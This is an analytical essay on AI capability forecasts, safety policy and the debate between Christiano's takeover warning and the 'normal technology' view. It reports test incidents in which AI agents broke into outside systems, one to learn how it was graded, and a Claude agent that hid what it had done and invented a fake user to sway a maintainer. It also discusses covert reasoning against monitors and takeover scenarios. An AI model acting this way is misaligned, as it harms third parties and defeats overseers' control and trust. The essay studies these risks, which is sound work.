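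Companies can also change a threshold as they approach it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause training in February 2026, and by August it had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some of these changes may be improvements, since people wrote the old rules with little experience of the systems involved. But a company has the strongest motive to loosen a rule just before the rule starts to restrict it. With public forecasts, outsiders would at least know when to look closely at such changes.

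### Research for models that don't exist yet

A safety project that starts now and takes two years will produce a method for the models of late 2028. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every seven months, those models could do tasks of about 430 hours, or two and a half months of work. If it doubles every 3.6 months, they could do tasks of about 4,000 hours, or two years of work. Having a person repeat a task to check it would be expensive in the slower case and too slow to be useful in the faster one. Researchers who expect fast progress therefore have reason to study other kinds of checking, such as having one model examine another's work.

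Forecasts often leave out properties that matter for safety, though this argument assumes they cover them. For example, OpenAI has been expanding its monitoring of chains of thought. Many safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, which would make that monitoring much less useful, but trends in test scores don't show when this would happen. Anthropic likewise says that one limitation of its risk assessment is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

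Safety may depend more on using known precautions than on better forecasts. In the best-known AI incident of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that known methods of AI control, meaning security measures that limit what agents can do, would have prevented it. If they are right, using those methods would have helped more than a better forecast. But they add that control is not a solved problem and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it now, and that advice itself depends on a forecast of capabilities.

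### Evidence from outside the companies

Governments have to decide what to require of AI companies, but the companies have most of the relevant data and a commercial interest in how the public interprets it. If public decisions should not depend entirely on the companies, somebody else has to measure the trajectory.

METR's reviews provide some support for this. For example, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from an indicator in the private version of the report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The numerical difference is trivial, but a reader could easily have concluded that the speedup was well below two.

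Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of these employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

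Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to assess. METR has published harsh criticism of the company's evidence, but outsiders can't see what it might have chosen not to investigate. Because of redactions, readers must also take much of METR's assessment of research acceleration on trust.

OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Using four assessors makes the findings less dependent on one group's connections, though OpenAI still decides which groups get access.

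METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators in September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Such facts are less open to dispute than forecasts, and forecasters need them too. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. But full independence can limit access to unreleased models, such as the Anthropic models that made a lasting acceleration visible.

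### Are the forecasts fit to guide policy?

Even good outside evidence usually arrives late. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment for governments led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave society exposed. Forecasts seem to offer a way out, but only if they are reliable enough.

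Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no set of similar past events to count and no accepted theory from which to derive the probability, so they can rely only on their own intuition.

This is a strong objection to forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 10%. If none happens, the first gave that outcome 99% and the second 90%, so somebody who had trusted them equally should now favor the first by only 52 to 48. If a catastrophe does happen, the evidence comes too late to be useful.

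Forecasts of capability are much easier to check than forecasts of extinction. If one forecaster expects a time horizon of 130 hours in a year and another expects 400, they will probably learn within that year who was closer, even if METR's measurement is off by a factor of 1.5. Forecasters can also learn from dozens of past models. A policymaker can therefore reject every published probability of extinction and still use a forecast of what next year's models will do.

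But a capability forecast doesn't show how much harm will follow, or whether people exaggerate the danger. A model that can find security flaws, for example, may help defenders as much as attackers. The argument that forecasts give people time to prepare depends on judging which abilities are dangerous enough to prepare for, but it doesn't require estimating the probability that the world will end.

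Kapoor and Narayanan come close to this position. They want policymakers to identify specific risks and defend against each one, and they consider cyberattacks by agents an urgent case. They can't be certain that AI will favor attackers, but they justify urgent action with a short-term forecast of capability, finding enough evidence that agents "might soon make widespread cyberoffense possible." They also admit that they underestimated how quickly abilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

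They would still rely less on forecasts than many safety researchers do, because they expect small incidents to give warning before large ones. The Hugging Face break-in fits this view, since it became public while agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. But an early incident helps only if there is enough time to respond before a serious one. If small harms begin at 40-hour tasks and serious ones at 400-hour tasks, the interval is about 23 months at the slower pace and 12 at the faster. So relying on incidents also requires some estimate of the growth rate.

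### Could forecasts make the race worse?

A forecast that powerful AI is two years away may alarm a regulator, but it may also persuade an investor to pay for more chips, or a government to demand that its own companies get there first. Forecasts can therefore shape what they predict, which Sarma and colleagues list among the limits of current methods. AI companies seem to be under such competitive pressure. In August, Axios found that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, but neither was stopping. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause on the grounds that a developer who stops alone doesn't stop the others.

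Keeping forecasts private would probably do little to slow the leading companies, because they have better data about their own models than any outsider. It would mainly keep legislators and the public uninformed. The objection is stronger against publishing how a company is speeding up its research, because rivals could copy it. Anthropic gave that reason for its redactions. Publishing the length of tasks that models can do, or how fast that length is growing, would help rivals much less. It could still attract investors and governments that were not paying attention, though it is hard to say how large this effect has been.

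### Preparing without dates

Some critics would drop dates and take precautions that make sense on any timeline. Defense planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts this way, as scenarios to plan for instead of point estimates. They also note that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that chance.

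A rough forecast is often enough to justify a cheap precaution. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million, and being without it when a dangerous ability arrives would cost $500 million. Building it now is worthwhile if there is more than a 4% chance that the ability will arrive before a safeguard started later would be ready. Even a rough forecast can usually show whether the chance is that high. If the precaution is a long pause in training that costs $400 million, the chance has to exceed 80%, so forecasts of 30% and 90% lead to different decisions. Supporters of more expensive measures therefore need more accurate forecasts.

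An alternative is to agree on triggers, observable events that oblige people to reconsider their plans. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Triggers need exact definitions. If "several weeks" means 80 hours of work at a 50% success rate, models will get there around the end of 2026 at the present pace. At an 80% success rate, starting from about eight hours in September, they will take until September 2027.

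A trigger also has to go off early enough. If a government starts preparing a safeguard that takes 12 months only when models can do a month of work, then at the faster pace models will be able to do ten months of work by the time the safeguard is ready. To have it ready in time, the government would have to set the trigger at a time horizon of 17 hours, or 51 hours if it expected the slower pace. It therefore has to predict how fast abilities will grow, even if it doesn't predict the year in which the ability will arrive. It would also have to check the growth rate more than once a year, because the rate can change and, at the present pace, the time horizon grows tenfold between annual reviews.

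## Is the near-term risk overstated?

How much a precaution is worth depends on how much harm AI could do in the next few years. Paul Christiano, who lost the Olympiad bet to Yudkowsky, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In a takeover as he defines it, AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wants to stop them has about as much chance as one person against the US military (definition quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

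If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" over the three years. For the next year alone, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the risk is nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the present course (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These numbers are consistent, because a coin flip over three years, spread evenly, is about 21% a year, and the 10% allows for some slowing.

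Christiano has become more alarmed about AI over time. In February 2023 he introduced a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, as "a little bit on the crazier end". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longtime believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Constantin reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that hundreds of AI results in mathematics within about a month and METR's findings at Anthropic helped change his view.

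His warning depends on four steps:

1. AI automates so much AI research that progress speeds up sharply and produces systems much better than people at almost everything.
2. These systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.
3. The developers don't notice in time, or notice and feel unable to stop.
4. The systems can take control and keep it.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano's main short-term worry is the first step. On the second, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. On the third, he considers the companies' risk assessment too immature to catch the problem and their security too weak to let them pause. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic and had enough access to take most of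 their work on algorithms. A company that slowed down for safety could then lose its methods to a rival that didn't. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed this, which could take six to 12 months.

If each of the four steps has an 84% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 50%. At 50% a step it is 6%, and at 25% a step it is 0.4%. People who differ only moderately about each step can therefore differ a hundredfold about the result. The first step is in dispute, since most estimates suggest that AI now speeds up AI research by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.7, far short of an explosion.

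### AI as a normal technology

The main objection comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think people and institutions will decide how it changes society, and that the change will take decades. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

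*AI as Normal Technology* separates three things that people often lump together as "AI progress". Methods make models more capable, and they are the only one of the three that benchmarks measure. Applications are products that use a method. Adoption happens when people and organizations change how they work to use those products. In Narayanan's slides on the paper, the method is the language model, the application is a code editor with AI built in, and early adoption is individuals making simple apps with it.

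Each stage has its own speed limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced data that improved the driving further, but this took over two decades because developers couldn't test the cars on harder roads until they were safe on easier ones. Adoption is slower still where it requires reorganization. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around the production line and then changed how they hired and trained people. Much of what an organization knows is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one.

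Survey data suggest that adoption is fast. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) states that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, and that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures don't measure how much people use AI. An employee who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as one who uses it all day. Employers also have a reason to be careful. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks beyond them.

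On loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability has to turn into power. Developers and users can limit what a system has access to, monitor it, and install automatic cutoffs. They argue that companies will want to do this because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and failed. They admit that social media went differently, because its harms were hard to trace to any one product and neither customers nor regulators punished the companies. Harm from an AI system quietly pursuing the wrong goal inside a company might also be hard to trace.

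*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until better measurements settled the matter. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of its theses, including the idea that speculative risks can be treated as a separate class and given low priority. The asteroid example supports the critics, because astronomers had seven years and could wait for better measurements. If Christiano's dates are even possible, AI researchers may have one to three years, and nobody has yet found a measurement that would settle whether the risk is real.

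### What the objectors now concede

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while announcing a new research organization, STABL. They chart views of AI on two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks outside the technology. They place many AI executives high only on the first axis, along with some of the industry's harshest critics, who try to keep society safe mainly by slowing AI down. People who defend existing professions and rules against AI rank high only on the second.

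Kapoor and his co-authors want to rank high on both. For example, AI may soon find drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. The three want to know whether drug testing can be made faster without becoming less safe, whereas an executive may ignore the trials and a defender of the status quo may treat them as the end of the discussion.

Kapoor and colleagues also concede more about AI-run AI research than Narayanan and Kapoor did in their 2025 essay. The pair accepted that unbounded speedups in methods were possible, but expected AI's role in research to grow gradually. They also thought the speed of progress in methods largely didn't matter, because benefits and risks came mainly from deployment. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure progress toward self-improving AI, partly to provide early warning. They still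 doubt the usual forecasts, which rest on tasks that are easy to check. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and its performance on open-ended ones, and point to the agents' research papers that reviewers rejected in July.

Christiano agrees about what to measure. He calls it an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government is 3, 6 or 12 months away. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a company should do before it has the answer.

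In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions have held up poorly, and *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, lists them among those that have failed or soon will. Alexander found that specialized AI forecasters already match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

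Neither result is conclusive. The forecasting prediction was about geopolitical events and especially about teams of people, and the essay had already objected that people often give to charity voluntarily. But the essay also said that AI would be much easier to control if the worry about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded, and there is now some evidence for that worry.

### Risks that do not wait for adoption

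Slow adoption protects people far better from harms that require widespread adoption, such as job losses, than from harms that a single early adopter can cause, such as misuse. Suppose each employer has a 10% chance per year of reorganizing its work around a new AI ability. After three years, about 27% will have done so, and job losses will be at roughly a quarter of their eventual level. If 20 criminal groups each have the same yearly chance of adopting the ability, there is an 88% chance that at least one will have it within the first year.

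Kapoor and Narayanan make the same distinction in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labor market but not their view of danger. He notes that American unemployment is below 5% and that employment is rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They rely instead on defenders getting at least as much help from AI as attackers do, and on society becoming better at absorbing attacks.

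Biological weapons are an intermediate case. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA regardless of what AI models can do. A cyberattack has few physical requirements that governments could control in this way.

An AI model can cause harm inside the company that develops it even if no one else uses it. The company can use a newly trained model to help develop the next one the same day, and Anthropic is already delegating a growing share of its AI development to AI systems. This undermines the 2025 premise that risks come mainly from deployment, if deployment means use by customers. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sorts AI catastrophes into families that include misuse, loss of control, and a few people gaining too much power, none of which requires most employers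 to use AI.

Bottlenecks could still matter in Christiano's last step. A system that escaped its developer's control would need money, machines and people's cooperation, and institutions might obstruct it as they obstruct a new product. Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could be capable enough to leave people little chance of controlling it. Evidence from present models doesn't come close to testing that claim, so a reader who rejects it can accept the rest of his argument and still reach a much lower estimate of the risk.

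### What the software flaws show

Both sides have made claims about cybersecurity that events can already test. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to help defenders, who can search their own systems and repair the flaws they find. In a later essay, they note that automated tools have found flaws at a superhuman scale for years. These tools were free to anyone and ended up strengthening defense.

More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase, but the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. This seems to support the normal view, since the increase in discoveries has not made the average flaw more dangerous.

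But the share stayed at 1.4% while the total doubled, so the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025 to about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026. The share may also rise, because attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded this autumn. On the other hand, many of the newly recorded flaws had probably existed for years, and they had to be found before anyone could fix them.

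Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. People who thought Anthropic was exaggerating were partly right. But a gain in exploiting flaws is less reassuring than a gain in finding them, which helps whoever repairs them. A working attack mostly helps attackers, although defenders also use one to show which flaws are urgent.

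Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so they could fix their own software first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that had been reported to the people responsible for the software. That is about 4% fixed, though the ledger may be missing some repairs. In October, Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap holds for Mythos Preview, downloadable models matched its cybersecurity abilities around the time of VulnCheck's count.

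The bottlenecks Narayanan and Kapoor describe are real here, but they slow defenders rather than attackers. Somebody has to read each report, write and test a fix, and persuade users to install it, while an attacker needs only one system whose owner hasn't installed it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They propose spending much more on defense and argue that restricting models gains only a few months. That estimate seems right given the size of the gap, but a few months are worth more to defenders who are that far behind.

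### When the tests reached real systems

Several companies' models broke into real outside systems during tests in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9, and assessed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

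After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, as reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

In Toronto, Christiano described a separate case reported by the UK's AI Security Institute (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). A Claude agent working on a test challenge had posted malicious code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, and a human maintainer was blocking the agent. The agent tried to hide what it had done and invented a second user to persuade the maintainer that its request was reasonable.

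A defender of the normal view can call these incidents industrial accidents, because people set up the tests badly, ordinary isolation would have contained the models, the companies disclosed what happened, and nothing irreversible followed. Anthropic found that its models acted recklessly but did not conceal what they did, which fits that description, though the British case does not. Anthropic's finding is also limited evidence, since the company was judging its own models and chose what to examine.

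The incidents are stronger evidence against one particular argument in the 2025 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a system that took orders too literally would fail in less important settings long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible, ignores traffic laws, and is promptly shut down and redesigned. In 2026 the models did fail their early tests, but the failures affected companies that had no part in the testing. Testing a system in stages protects the public only if the stages are isolated from the outside world, and several leading developers had not isolated theirs.

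### Does ability imply hostile aims?

Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, thinks public discussion rests on a "Skynet fallacy", named after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Being good at mathematics doesn't make a system malicious, and *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) repeats a prediction from 2024 that a catastrophe from failed alignment is much more likely than one from "malignant agency".

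That is true, but Christiano's warning doesn't depend on hatred. He argues that developers train models to get high scores, and that a model that learns to pursue the score may treat people as obstacles whenever they get in the way. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, said there that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. The maintainer in the British test encountered something like this, an agent that was only trying to finish its challenge. Butterick himself considers it plausible that AI systems will break out of confinement, and says they already have.

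Cheating to complete a task is still far from seeking lasting control. In the incidents, models persisted toward goals that testers had set, and none of the incidents shows a model keeping a secret aim from one task to the next. The evidence therefore supports only a weak form of Christiano's second step. This doesn't mean that today's models are harmless by character, since METR's reviewers rated Anthropic's risk as low mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

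In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the larger danger, which arguments about rogue AI miss, is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies. He thinks people who find rogue AI implausible wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. If he is right, perfectly obedient systems could also be disastrous, and the objection about aims removes only part of the risk.

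### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, traces the phrase "artificial intelligence" to a 1955 grant proposal and says it was a marketing term from the start. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) argues that people who speak earnestly of thinking machines draw persuasive force from science fiction, and that grouping unrelated programs under one name is part of the sales pitch. The same suspicion easily extends to warnings, because a company that warns its product might overthrow a government also implies that the product is very impressive. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) quotes the magazine *n+1* calling the word "intelligence" the industry's greatest feat of marketing, and criticizes the American left for using such views as a reason not to take AI seriously.

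Christiano has a stake in this debate. He heads the Alignment Research Center, whose work matters more if he is right, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. Constantin reports that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. His demands would be unusual advertising, though, because he wants OpenAI and its rivals to stop improving their algorithms and tells the public that amateurs have been inside their systems. A pause might suit companies already ahead, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted one on his terms.

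Warnings have not obviously won the companies much political favor either. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and may prefer this account, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that opportunity, not risk, has driven many political decisions in 2025 and 2026. A motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, not evidence that it is false. Hostile outsiders can examine the number of exploited flaws and the break-ins but not Christiano's coin flip, so a suspicious reader can reasonably give the coin flip less weight.

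### Do future dangers crowd out present harms?

In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (2026), Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney criticize the problems built into AI systems already on sale, the companies behind those systems, and governments increasingly "in the thrall" of those companies. A related complaint is that talk of an AI uprising distracts people from harms that are happening now. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, found only one speaker making that complaint, compared with six who blamed complacency and denial for delaying safety work.

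The complaint is weak as a claim about attention. Very few Americans named technology as the country's main problem at the end of 2025, so worry about AI takeover can hardly have used up the public's concern. Several of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as requiring companies to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers, would help with both kinds of harm.

The claim that the near-term risk is overstated is much stronger when it is about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the worst effects of a normal technology to include inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power, and they argue that some defenses against superintelligence would make these worse. Restricting powerful models to a few closely guarded companies might contain a dangerous system, but it would give those companies even more power. Christiano's plan to guard training secrets more closely takes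 this approach. Releasing models freely spreads the power, but nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. This conflict would remain even if the two camps cooperated, so the size of the near-term risk matters a great deal.

### What would favor each side by the end of 2028

Some of the disagreement will become easier to judge within two years. The table lists results that one side expects more than the other:

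| What to watch | Would favor Christiano | Would favor Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended research by agents | Expert reviewers accept papers that agents wrote alone | Reviewers keep rejecting them while scores on checkable tasks rise |
| Inventing training methods | Agents match a human method they have never seen | Agents still achieve a small part of its gain |
| Incidents during tests | Models get around better isolation, or hide what they did | Incidents become rare once companies use known controls |
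| Software flaws | Attackers exploit a growing share, and repairs fall further behind | The share falls as defenders clear the backlog |
| Pauses | A company sees alarming behavior and carries on for fear of rivals | Companies stop, fix the problem and resume |

The baseline for inventing methods is the best model's 15% score in Epoch AI's October test. OpenAI's pause in September is an early result for the last row and favors the normal view, although stopping for 11 days is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping for the six to 12 months Christiano wants.

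Unemployment figures will be weak evidence about the risk of AI takeover, because both sides can expect slow change in most workplaces. If no developer slows down and superintelligence hasn't arrived by November 2027, that would also be weak evidence. Christiano gave that outcome about a two-thirds chance, and a skeptic might have given it 98%, so it would favor the skeptic by only about three to two. If superintelligence did arrive, that would favor Christiano by about 17 to one, but there might be little time left to act on the evidence.
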